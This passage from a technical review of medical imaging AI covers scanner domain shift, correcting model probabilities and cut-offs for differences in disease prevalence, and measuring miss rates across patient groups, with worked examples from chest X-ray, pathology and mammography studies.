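Scores also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons on a test of 32 cancer types from TCGA, by five points on average. SPECTRA may have removed site signatures that the original models were using to recognise the cancers, which would be desirable, or it may have removed useful biological information. These experiments don't show which happened, but testing the models on the same cancers from hospitals outside TCGA could.

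Filiot and colleagues reported a similar gain in July 2026. Their fine-tuning raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 without reducing performance on other benchmarks. But SPECTRA's developers say that, as of September, the paper had not described the training method, so other labs could not repeat it.

#### Correcting from a single slide

In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) propose a method for hospitals that have neither matched scans nor the means to retrain an encoder. It compares other regions of the slide with similar tissue from a reference scanner, estimates how far the new scanner has shifted them, and uses this to predict and subtract the shift in the region of interest. Learning the correction requires matched scans, but the hospital only has to supply an ordinary scan.

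On 48 slides scanned on five machines, the method reduced the distance between embeddings of the same tissue by 16% to 39%. Simpler corrections did about as well. With one of the two encoders, applying a single linear formula to all slides cut the average distance from 18.7 to 9.6, while the method cut it to 11.5. Using regions from the same slide, rather than from another slide on the same scanner, accounted for only 6% to 9% of the improvement.

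Hou and Huang also planned to test the method on grading prostate cancer, but at most six patients had slides suitable for training, fewer than the minimum of ten the researchers had set. Nobody yet knows whether the correction improves diagnosis.

For a team that can choose its encoder, SPECTRA has the broadest evidence, and its developers have released weights for some models. A team with a finished product for one task and access to several scanners could use ScanGen. The evidence that either would reduce mistakes in hospitals is still indirect.

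### X-rays, CT and MRI

Changing the scanner affects model performance more for some types of imaging than others. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) tested 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner, and performance dropped in 11 when the scanner changed. On average, the drop was largest for MRI, moderate for X-ray and smallest for CT. One likely reason is that CT scanners report density on a standard scale fixed by air and water, whereas the brightness of an MRI scan has no fixed unit.

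The most direct recent test of image-text models for X-rays is *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026). The researchers trained models on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, using either standard English phrases made from its labels or machine translations of its reports. They tested whether the models could match X-rays to their texts in OpenI, a US collection from Indiana. The models ranked the right text in the top ten of 6,800 candidates for at most 0.22% of X-rays, compared with 0.15% by chance.

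The model did poorly even on PadChest, so it had little ability to transfer. It ranked the right text among the top ten of 15,000 candidates for only 0.26% of PadChest X-rays, compared with 0.07% by chance. The test was also very strict, because it accepted only the exact text paired with the image, and many X-rays have nearly identical texts. The apparent failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence of how a well-trained model such as CheXzero would do in Indiana.

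Bouaziz and colleagues also looked for source marks in the embeddings. OpenI doesn't record which hospital took each X-ray, so they used the dataset's folder names as a stand-in, and a simple classifier could predict the folder from the embeddings. The folders may not correspond to hospitals, so this is weaker evidence than the pathology results. They then tried three ways to remove the information. The one that removed the most, a layer that evens out contrast and style within each image, also reduced the model's performance on its medical task the most.

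## Setting thresholds when disease prevalence differs

Even if a model works well on images from a new hospital's scanners, most of its alarms there can be false if far fewer patients are ill. Yang and colleagues, who compared six chest X-ray datasets, report pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in 28.4% of images in SIIM, a dataset from a pneumothorax competition, and in 0.3% of images in PadChest.

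Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on both. For every 10,000 images, it would produce these results:

| | SIIM | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a pneumothorax | 2,840 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged (90%) | 2,556 | 27 |
| Images without one | 7,160 | 9,970 |
| Of these, flagged (10%) | 716 | 997 |
| All flagged images | 3,272 | 1,024 |
| Share of flagged images with a pneumothorax | 78% | 2.6% |

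The last row is the positive predictive value. If π is the prevalence, the formula is:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × π / ( sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) )

The same model's alarms would be correct 46% of the time on CheXpert, where 8.7% of images show a pneumothorax, 31% on the NIH dataset (4.7%), 24% on MIMIC-CXR (3.4%) and 6% on VinDr, a dataset from Hanoi (0.7%). The NIH and SIIM images both come from Bethesda, so the gap between their prevalences, 4.7% and 28.4%, probably reflects how the organisers of the SIIM competition chose their images. A dataset's prevalence can therefore be a poor guide to the prevalence at the hospital that supplied it.

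Negative results are also easy to misread when a disease is rare. In PadChest, 99.97% of the images the model labelled negative would have no pneumothorax, but 99.7% of all the images have none.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports how cancer prevalence would affect a system that recommends needle biopsies. If 5% of nodules were cancerous, 29% of its recommendations would be correct, rising to 95% if 70% were cancerous.

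### Correcting a probability for a new prevalence

A change in prevalence also makes a model's probabilities wrong, but a simple formula can correct them. It uses odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

odds after seeing the image = odds before seeing it × L

The odds before seeing the image come from the prevalence, π/(1 − π). L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common such an image is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. If the disease looks the same at both hospitals, L is the same too. Dividing by the old hospital's starting odds and multiplying by the new one's gives the correction:

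new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

For a score of 0.5 from a model trained at SIIM's prevalence and used at PadChest's:

1. The old odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1.
2. The starting odds in SIIM are 0.284/0.716 = 0.397, so L is 1/0.397 = 2.52.
3. The starting odds in PadChest are 0.003/0.997 = 0.00301.
4. The new odds are 0.00301 × 2.52 = 0.0076, which is a probability of about 0.0075.

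The image is still two and a half times as typical of a pneumothorax as of a healthy chest, but where only 3 images in 1,000 show a pneumothorax, the chance that this one does is below 1%. At PadChest's prevalence, the original score would have to be 0.992 for that chance to reach 50%.

The correction does not change the AUC, but it changes what a cut-off means. If doctors consider a missed pneumothorax 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they should flag anyone whose true probability of having one is above 1%. That means flagging original scores above 0.01 at SIIM's prevalence and above 0.57 at PadChest's.

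The old prevalence in the formula must be the one the model effectively learned from. Developers often give rare diseases extra weight in training, which can make a model behave as if half its training patients had been sick. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that estimates the risk of 11 heart problems from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Among 45,878 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the model's average estimated risk of fluid around the heart was 39%, but only 0.6% of the patients had it.

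Otabor and colleagues corrected the odds using only the prevalences published with the model, which amounts to starting from a prevalence of 50%. On the model's own test set, this reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 25.1 percentage points to 1.4. In Boston, refitting the probabilities on local labels worked better for the conditions whose prevalence differed most from the training data.

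### Estimating prevalence without labels

A hospital may not know its prevalence if nobody has labelled its scans. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it from the model's scores alone. Their method starts with the training prevalence as a first guess and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every patient's score using the current guess.
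2. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next guess.

It stops when the guess no longer changes. This is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

In a hypothetical example, half the X-rays in a training set show an effusion. The model gives hazy films a score of 80% and clear films a score of 20%, and both scores are calibrated. So 80% of the films with an effusion are hazy, as are 20% of those without one. At a walk-in clinic, 320 of 1,000 unlabelled films are hazy.

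The average score at the clinic is 39%. Correcting the scores for a prevalence of 39% lowers their average to 32%, and repeating the correction with each new average gives 28%, 26% and eventually 20%. A prevalence of 20% fits the data exactly, since 160 of the 200 films with an effusion and 160 of the other 800 would be hazy. The correction lowers the probability of an effusion in a hazy film from 80% to 50%.

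An older method gets the same answer here by solving 0.32 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π), where 0.32 is the share of hazy films. This method uses only the share of patients the model flags, while EM uses every score, which helps when scores vary more finely.

Saerens and colleagues tested EM on three sets of clinical measurements. They trained small neural networks on 50 sick and 50 healthy patients and applied them to groups in which 20% were sick.

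| Disease | Estimated prevalence | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected with the estimate | Accuracy, corrected with the true 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorder | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

An error of five percentage points in the estimated prevalence matters little when the true prevalence is 20%, but it would be serious at 0.3%. In the PadChest example, an estimate of 5% would turn the score of 0.5 into a probability of 12% instead of 0.75%. The estimates may also be biased towards the training prevalence. On artificial data where 10% of cases were positive, the average estimate was 14.7%.

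Correcting for a small estimated change in prevalence can slightly lower accuracy if the prevalence has not changed. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first using a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the estimated prevalence fits the model's scores significantly better than the old one. In their main experiment, the test detected every real change and gave no false alarms.

*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), the journal version of *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), reports that prevalence could be estimated accurately across 30 medical image classification tasks. Its workflow uses the estimate to adjust a trained model without any labels from the new hospital.

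The method needs good probabilities to start from. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that EM is sure to find the true prevalence only if the model is fully calibrated. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends recalibrating the model before using EM, which requires labels from the training hospital but none from the new one.

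### When the disease looks different

The correction assumes that the ratio L is the same at both hospitals, but L changes if disease is milder at one of them. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) explains that EM can find the true prevalence even if the images change, as long as L does not.

Suppose the effusions at the walk-in clinic are small, so only half of them look hazy, while the true prevalence is still 20%. The clinic now has 100 hazy films with an effusion and 160 without, or 260 in total. Solving 0.26 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) gives an estimated prevalence of 10%. After correction with that estimate, the model gives patients with clear films a 2.7% chance of an effusion, but 13.5% of them have one. The error can't be detected from the scores, because a clinic with 10% prevalence and effusions of the usual size would also have 260 hazy films.

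*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) provides evidence that detection varies with how likely a patient is to have the disease. The study used clinical text to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray, then applied one cut-off to all patients. The model detected 19% of pneumothoraces in the quarter of patients least likely to have one, and 61% in the quarter most likely to. (The paper calls these figures specificity, but they must be sensitivity, because the cut-off gave 95% specificity overall.) Lower-risk patients may tend to have smaller pneumothoraces. A model tested mainly on high-risk patients would then miss more cases in a low-risk clinic than its published sensitivity suggests.

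A new scanner can also shift the scores, and EM could mistake that for a change in prevalence.

### Scores that were never probabilities

In zero-shot classification, the "probability" of a disease comes from comparing the image's similarity to text describing the disease with its similarity to text describing the disease's absence. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) describes a common method, which averages the embeddings of ten phrases that describe the disease, separately averages those of ten that describe its absence, and converts the image's similarities to the two averages into numbers that add up to 1.

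Similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give the disease a score of 51%. Dividing both by a temperature of 0.01 first, as contrastive models often do, raises the score to 99%. Neither score depends on how common the disease is, and there is no training prevalence to put into the formula.

Sadman, Zulkernine and Kwan (2025), in *Interpreting Biomedical VLMs on High-Imbalance Out-of-Distributions*, tested BiomedCLIP on IU X-ray, the Indiana collection also called OpenI. A program labelled about 2,400 of its 3,955 reports "no finding" and only 20 pneumothorax. In zero-shot classification, BiomedCLIP over-predicted every label, with an F1 score of 0.749 for "no finding" and 0.021 for pneumothorax. By those counts, a model that gave every label to every X-ray would score about 0.75 and 0.01.

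Sadman and colleagues used some of the Indiana images either to train a small classifier on top of the frozen encoder or to retrain the image encoder as well. This helped with common findings but not with rare ones.

| Finding | Zero-shot | Small classifier | Encoder retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.216 | 0.421 | 0.490 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.080 | 0.343 | 0.387 |
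| Atelectasis | 0.135 | 0.410 | 0.091 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| Average of 14 labels | 0.105 | 0.183 | 0.235 |

The retrained model scored zero on seven of the 14 labels, so for those findings it had gone from raising too many alarms to raising no correct ones. The pneumothorax results mean little because the test set, a fifth of the data, would contain only about four cases. Sadman and colleagues do not describe trying a separate cut-off for each finding, which would be a simple first remedy for over-prediction.

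Models that answer questions in words can pick up a prevalence from the few solved examples that users often include in the prompt. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) varied these examples for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when detecting cancer in skin photographs from DDI and pneumothorax in X-rays from CheXpert. The more positive examples the prompt contained, the more often the models answered "yes".

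The models also learned different rates for different groups. When the examples showed more cancer in one skin-tone group than in the other, the gap between the models' answers for the two groups grew by up to 30 percentage points. When the groups were men and women and the images were chest X-rays, the largest effect was closer to 10 points. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the models could easily recognise skin tone but were much worse at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray.

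GPT-4o showed little bias between skin tones without examples, but when given examples with equal disease rates, it predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin than for light skin. Its F1 score rose for dark skin and fell for light skin, whichever group the examples came from. The tests used only 104 photographs and 100 X-rays, and newer models may behave differently.

Xu and colleagues advise matching the disease rate in a prompt's examples to the rate among the intended patients, both overall and within each group. This is sensible for a common disease, but at a prevalence of 0.3% a prompt would need more than 300 examples to include one pneumothorax. The odds formula also can't correct a yes-or-no answer afterwards, because the formula needs a probability.

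### Resetting the cut-off with local labels

A hospital that can label some of its own images can choose a new cut-off directly. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) tested how much this helps in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. They trained 45 networks, each on one of three public datasets, and tested each network on the other two. They first kept the cut-off chosen on the training dataset, then chose a new one using 10% of the new images (48 to 70 photographs).

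| | Original dataset | New datasets, original cut-off | New datasets, new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83% | 73% | 61% |
| Specificity | 87% | 51% | 67% |
| Average of the two | 85% | 62% | 64% |

Glaucoma made up 26% to 56% of the images in the three datasets, but prevalence alone cannot explain these losses, because sensitivity and specificity would have stayed the same if only the prevalence had changed. The images, the labels or the cropping must have differed too. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.70, which means the model more often scored patients without glaucoma above patients with it, and changing the cut-off cannot correct that ranking. Labelling more of the new images raised the average of sensitivity and specificity only slightly, from 63% with 5% of them labelled to 65% with 30%.

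Some of the original cut-offs were arbitrary. Thirteen of the 15 networks trained on ACRIMA, a Spanish dataset, perfectly separated healthy from diseased eyes in its validation images, so many different cut-offs looked equally good. On another Spanish dataset, these networks flagged most of the healthy eyes as diseased.

At a screening prevalence of about 3.5%, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 67%, about 6% of the people referred would have the disease. Rahman and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which gives equal weight to the false-negative and false-positive rates. They suggest that screening programmes choose cut-offs to reach a target sensitivity instead, but they did not test this.

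*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* reports a similar limit for diabetic eye disease. The best referral cut-off was 0.187 on the original dataset but 0.007 on a new one. Refitting on labels from the new dataset recovered only about a third of the loss in grading quality.

### Steps for a new hospital

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that hospitals can rarely reset cut-offs, and tests its models with the original ones. This is a fair test of what happens when a hospital leaves them unchanged, but one that can spare a radiologist for a few days would do better to reset them. The order of the steps below largely follows *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*.

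1. Freeze the model and collect local images. A run of consecutive patients gives the prevalence and the specificity. At a prevalence of 0.3%, however, 1,000 images would include about three pneumothoraces, so the hospital should search its old reports for more, including small ones. With 100 sick patients, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six points.
2. Split the patients into a calibration group and a test group, keeping all of one person's images together.
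3. Recalibrate on the first group. If only the prevalence differs, the odds correction may be enough. With more labels, the hospital can use Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, one to shift the scores and one to stretch them. If it added extra sick patients, it must then correct the probabilities back to its real prevalence.
4. Choose the cut-off that reaches the target sensitivity, and calculate how many patients it would flag each week. If radiologists can't check that many, the hospital should look for a better model rather than quietly raise the cut-off.
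5. Test once on the second group.

Temperature scaling, another popular recalibration method, is a poor substitute in step 3 because it does not adjust for prevalence. It divides every score by the same number before converting it to a probability, which can reduce overconfidence. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* describes a model developed on data where 73.9% of cases were benign and tested on data where 52.2% were. Correcting for prevalence reduced the model's calibration error on the test data.

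A hospital with no labels can still compare models. Larrea and colleagues ranked six models for detecting pneumonia in PadChest, using only unlabelled PadChest images and labelled images from elsewhere. When they trained a small classifier on each model's embeddings, the ranking was close to the true one. But they had first matched PadChest's pneumonia rate to that of the labelled data, so the test didn't show whether the method works when prevalence differs. A ranking also doesn't provide a threshold.

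#### Checking again as patients change

Prevalence also changes over time, for example with the seasons (*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, 2026). A trial in England's breast screening programme shows that an old cut-off can soon cause problems. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues set the cut-off for Google's mammography model using scans from around 2016. In 2023 they ran the model at 12 London sites without letting its results affect any woman's care.

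The model flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one breast screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Raising the cut-off after about two weeks reduced the model's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC for each breast was 0.98, the same as on the older scans, so the AUC alone would not have revealed the high recall rates.

Recall rates are useful for monitoring because they are available immediately. Only 73 of the 9,266 women had a cancer found at screening, too few for a weekly count of missed cancers to mean much. But a recall rate can rise for two reasons. If more women have cancer, the model should flag more of them and the cut-off should stay the same. If a new machine has raised everyone's score, the cut-off should go up. The human readers' recall rate can help distinguish the two, and checking a sample of the flagged scans should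 confirm which it is. Kelly and colleagues also saw large swings from week to week, so one unusual week is not a reason to change the cut-off.

### Separate cut-offs for patient groups

Prevalence can differ between groups of patients at the same hospital, which raises the question of whether each group should have its own cut-off. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have an effusion. As before, 80% of films with an effusion are hazy, as are 20% of films without one. An older patient with a hazy film then has a 63% chance of having an effusion, and a younger patient has a 31% chance.

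If the hospital flags everyone above 50%, it finds 80% of the effusions in older patients and none in younger ones. With a cut-off of 30% for younger patients, it would find 80% of their effusions too, but 69% of the alarms in that group would be false, compared with 37% for older patients.

The argument for separate cut-offs is that a sick person should not be more likely to go undiagnosed because their group is healthier on average. The argument against is that patients with the same risk should be treated the same way. With finer scores, this hospital might send home an older patient with a 40% risk and call back a younger one with a 31% risk.

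When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect model can't have both equal error rates and probabilities that mean the same thing in every group, and more data cannot resolve this conflict. Yang and colleagues found that, among models that decide whether a chest X-ray is normal, those with smaller differences in error rates between age groups had larger differences in calibration (correlation −0.85). For race, the correlation was −0.64. These models differed in their training rather than their cut-offs, but the conflict is the same.

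Separate cut-offs for each group also have practical problems. The hospital has to know each patient's group, but it may record race badly or not at all. Many groups are also too small to set a reliable cut-off. Kelly and colleagues had 115,973 women in their main study, but only 1,132 of mixed ethnicity. At the overall cancer rate, about 20 of those women would have had cancer, which gives the measured sensitivity a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. A cut-off based on so few cases could easily be worse than a shared one.

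Recorded prevalence can be biased. If doctors have missed more disease in one group, its recorded rate is too low, and adjusting scores to that rate lowers them for patients whom doctors already underdiagnose. This is a strong reason to check the labels before applying the odds correction separately by race.

Separate cut-offs are easier to justify for age, which hospitals record reliably and which is directly linked to many diseases. A hospital could reasonably start with one cut-off and measure the false-negative rate in every group with enough sick patients. It could then lower the cut-off for a group whose rate is clearly too high, and report how many extra false alarms that group gets.

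## Testing a model at other hospitals and in each patient group

Once a hospital has chosen a model and set its cut-off, it needs to know how often the model will be wrong, and for which patients. A thorough test has five steps:

1. Find patients for an external test, and check that the training data does not include any of them.
2. Fix the cut-off on other patients before looking at any test results. A cut-off chosen on the test patients will suit them better than it suits anyone else.
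3. Calculate the miss rate (another name for the false-negative rate) and the false-positive rate for each group and for combined groups, such as women over 80, with an interval around each rate.
4. Have clinicians read the same images, and calculate their error rates in the same way.
5. Run the model again without the image. Whatever score it still reaches did not come from looking at the patient.

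### Results from outside hospitals

Few researchers test a model both on patients from its original hospital and on patients from elsewhere. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six CT and MRI studies published between January 2022 and June 2025 that reported both. AUC fell by a median of about 0.03 on patients from elsewhere. Four of the six studies reported sensitivity and specificity in both settings, and only one of them found a loss of specificity of up to 24 percentage points.

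| Task | Sensitivity, original → outside | Specificity, original → outside |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza on chest CT | 87.9% → 83.4% | 87.2% → 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% |
| MRI of the nasopharynx (upper throat) | 79.5% → 74.3% | 91% → 92.8% |
| Neck fracture on CT | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% |

Specificity rose in two of the four and barely changed in a third. It fell in the neck fracture study, where the outside patients were older people with injuries and only 50 had no fracture. With so few people, the measured specificity of 70% has a confidence interval of about 56% to 81%, so the true loss could be nearer 13 points than 24. Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in the spine or the quality of the scans may explain the drop. Worn bone that resembles a crack would cause false alarms without making real fractures harder to find, which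 fits the unchanged sensitivity.

Suleman and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, 81% of which performed worse on external data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. Six newer studies are too few to show that models now generalise better.

### Why small groups mislead

A test that is large enough overall can be far too small for its subgroups. Suppose the walk-in clinic tests its effusion model, and 20 of the patients with an effusion are over 80. The model misses four of them, a miss rate of 20%. A different 20 patients could easily have produced a different number. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. If p is the measured rate, n is the number of sick patients and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then:

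interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here the interval is (0.296 ± 0.200) / 1.192, so the model could be missing anywhere from about 8% to 42% of patients.

| Sick patients in the group | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% |
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% |

Only sick patients count towards the sample size for a miss rate, and comparing two groups takes more of them than measuring one group. If the true miss rates are 10% and 20%, a test needs about 200 sick patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 15% and 20%, it needs about 900 in each group.

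Many researchers calculate the interval by bootstrapping instead of using a formula. A program draws patients at random from the test set, putting each one back after the draw, until the new set is as large as the original. It recalculates the rate, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works well for large groups. But if the model missed none of 14 patients, every resample will also contain no misses, and the interval will run from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 22%. Bootstrapped intervals are also too narrow if some patients have many images and the program draws images rather than patients.

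### Early evidence of underdiagnosis gaps

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* is an early large study of which patients chest X-ray models miss. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise X-rays with no finding, using MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH dataset, and all three combined (707,626 images). They then counted how often the networks labelled a sick patient "no finding".

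In MIMIC-CXR, the networks missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had a higher rate of missed disease than those in one. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The same groups had fewer false alarms. If the networks had simply been less accurate for these patients, both kinds of error should have increased, so the networks seem to have been biased towards classifying them as healthy.

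The pattern reversed in the NIH data, where men and patients over 80 had the highest miss rates. That test set contained only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits people because they have a disease its researchers are studying, so its patients are unusual. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out groups with 15 or fewer members, but that limit is lenient, because three misses among 16 sick patients would still give a confidence interval for the miss rate of 7% to 43%.

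A network can favour one prediction for a group only if it can recognise the group in some way. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from medical images, including chest X-rays, although human readers do no better than chance. Nobody has fully explained what the networks detect. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately, including at another institution. They predicted race poorly, and apparently only through other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The evidence from X-rays may therefore not apply to every kind of image.

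In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested whether gaps remain when the groups are otherwise alike. They studied a model that its developers had pretrained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States. They added small classifiers to it and tested them on CheXpert images, resampling the test set to even out race, age and disease rates. Each classifier had one cut-off, chosen so that 20% of all healthy patients would get a false alarm. The score was sensitivity minus the false-positive rate.

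For pleural effusion, the score for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average across groups. For "no finding", the score for women was 6.8% to 7.8% below it. An ordinary network trained on CheXpert had smaller gaps and did better overall, so the larger and more varied pretraining data did not prevent these gaps. However, Glocker and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on Stanford patients, so the study was not an external test.

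### CheXzero and the radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, took the first four of the five steps with CheXzero, an image-text model. CheXzero learned from the X-rays and reports in MIMIC-CXR without disease labels, and it labels images by zero-shot classification. Yang and colleagues applied it to MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH data from the United States, PadChest from Spain, and VinDr from Vietnam.

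On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero matched or outperformed three radiologists, with an AUC of 0.917 for enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central part of the chest, which contains the heart), 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity. But its underdiagnosis gaps between patient groups were larger than the radiologists' average gaps for all three findings. On MIMIC-CXR, it more often labelled sick patients "no finding" if they were women, younger or Black, and especially if they were Black women. Miss rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. A second image-text model, KAD, gave similar results.

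The comparison with the radiologists is less certain than its p-values make it look. For the sex gap in enlarged cardiomediastinum, Yang and colleagues report p = 1.28 × 10⁻¹³¹ from a rank-sum test, which measures how often a number from one list exceeds a number from another. A p-value that small requires long lists, but there were only one model and three radiologists, each with one gap, so the lists almost certainly came from the 1,000 bootstrap resamples. If so, drawing more resamples would make the p-value smaller without adding any patients.

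The p-values can be converted into the share of pairings in which the model's gap was larger than the radiologists'. If each list had 1,000 values, that share was about 82% for sex, 78% for age, 76% for race, and 90% for white men against Black women. A one-sided test at the usual level would require about 95%. The differences are in the direction that Yang and colleagues describe, but they could still be due to chance. Comparing the model and the radiologists on the same resampled patients might give stronger evidence.

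Some of the groups were also very small. If the test set had the same demographic mix as CheXpert, it would include about 36 images of Black patients, 17 of them of Black women. Even if half of those 17 showed the finding, the miss rate for Black women would depend on eight or nine images. Still, Yang and colleagues saw larger gaps for the model with other findings and on the Vietnamese images, which is stronger evidence than the p-values.

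The patient groups in MIMIC-CXR contain tens of thousands of images, so chance is not a concern. But the group sizes match the whole dataset, which suggests that most of the images were also in CheXzero's training data. Another weakness is that software rather than doctors assigned the labels.

#### The gaps in PadChest

Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on unfamiliar findings using 39,053 physician-labelled images from PadChest. They examined 48 findings that had more than 100 examples each and for which CheXzero had an AUC of at least 0.7. CheXzero's miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of these findings. The largest difference was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules (small round spots in the lungs).

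A 5-point difference can easily arise by chance when a finding appears in few images. Multiple nodules appeared in only 102. If half of those images came from each sex and the model's true miss rate was 30% for both, the measured difference would still exceed 5 points about 58% of the time. The 31 findings are therefore weak evidence of a sex gap unless most of them had far more images. The reported interval for multiple nodules, 22.5 to 26.0 points, is also much too narrow. With 51 images of each sex, the margin would be at least 12 points either way.

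The age gaps are much harder to explain by chance. The miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 differed by more than 20 percentage points for 45 of the 48 findings. Even for the rarest findings, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about a quarter of the time.

The largest gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, which help a patient breathe through an opening in the neck. The model detected the tube in every image from one age group and in none from the other. There were 163 images with these tubes across all ages. If they had the same age mix as PadChest as a whole, about 14 came from patients aged 18 to 40 and 38 from patients over 80. The dataset has 2.4 images per patient on average, so the 14 images may have come from only six people, or fewer, since patients with these tubes often stay in hospital for weeks and may be imaged many times. A large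 gap is still likely, but its true size is unknown, and it concerns detecting a device rather than a disease.

#### What the embeddings reveal

Yang and colleagues also measured how well a simple classifier could identify each group from CheXzero's embeddings, using 480 MIMIC-CXR images balanced by age, sex and race. The classifier identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, Black patients with 0.78 and Black women with 0.83. Three radiologists judged sex fairly well from the same images, age much less well, and race only slightly better than chance.

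As with hospital marks, this does not show that CheXzero uses the information as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues tried adding the patient's group to the text descriptions, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia, so the cause of the gaps may differ between findings. They also compared CheXzero with an ordinary network trained on labels. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR test images but generally larger ones at the other hospitals.

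### When case mix looks like unfairness

Two groups can have different miss rates even if the model treats every film the same way. For example, a model that finds 95% of large effusions and 50% of small ones, in men and women alike, will miss a larger share of effusions in whichever sex has the higher proportion of small ones.

| | Large effusions | Small effusions | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men with an effusion | 60 | 40 | 3 + 20 = 23 |
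| 100 women with an effusion | 20 | 80 | 1 + 40 = 41 |

The miss rate is 18 points higher for women only because more of them have small effusions. This is a difference in case mix, meaning the mix of conditions in a group and their severity.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, although they do not present it as one. They tested eight AI systems on questions about MIMIC-CXR images. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-7B, was a language model that received only the question, yet it had the largest difference in accuracy between women and men, 5.9 points. Because it never saw the X-rays, the difference almost certainly came from the questions, such as which findings they covered and how often the right answer was yes.

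Comparing men and women with effusions of the same size would remove the gap in the invented example. A hospital should report both the matched and unmatched results. The matched comparison shows whether the model reads similar films differently for men and women. The unmatched comparison shows which group's disease the model misses more often, and this still matters to women with small effusions even if effusion size explains the gap.

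Disease rates also affect which group seems to be worse off. In this invented example, 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients have an X-ray.
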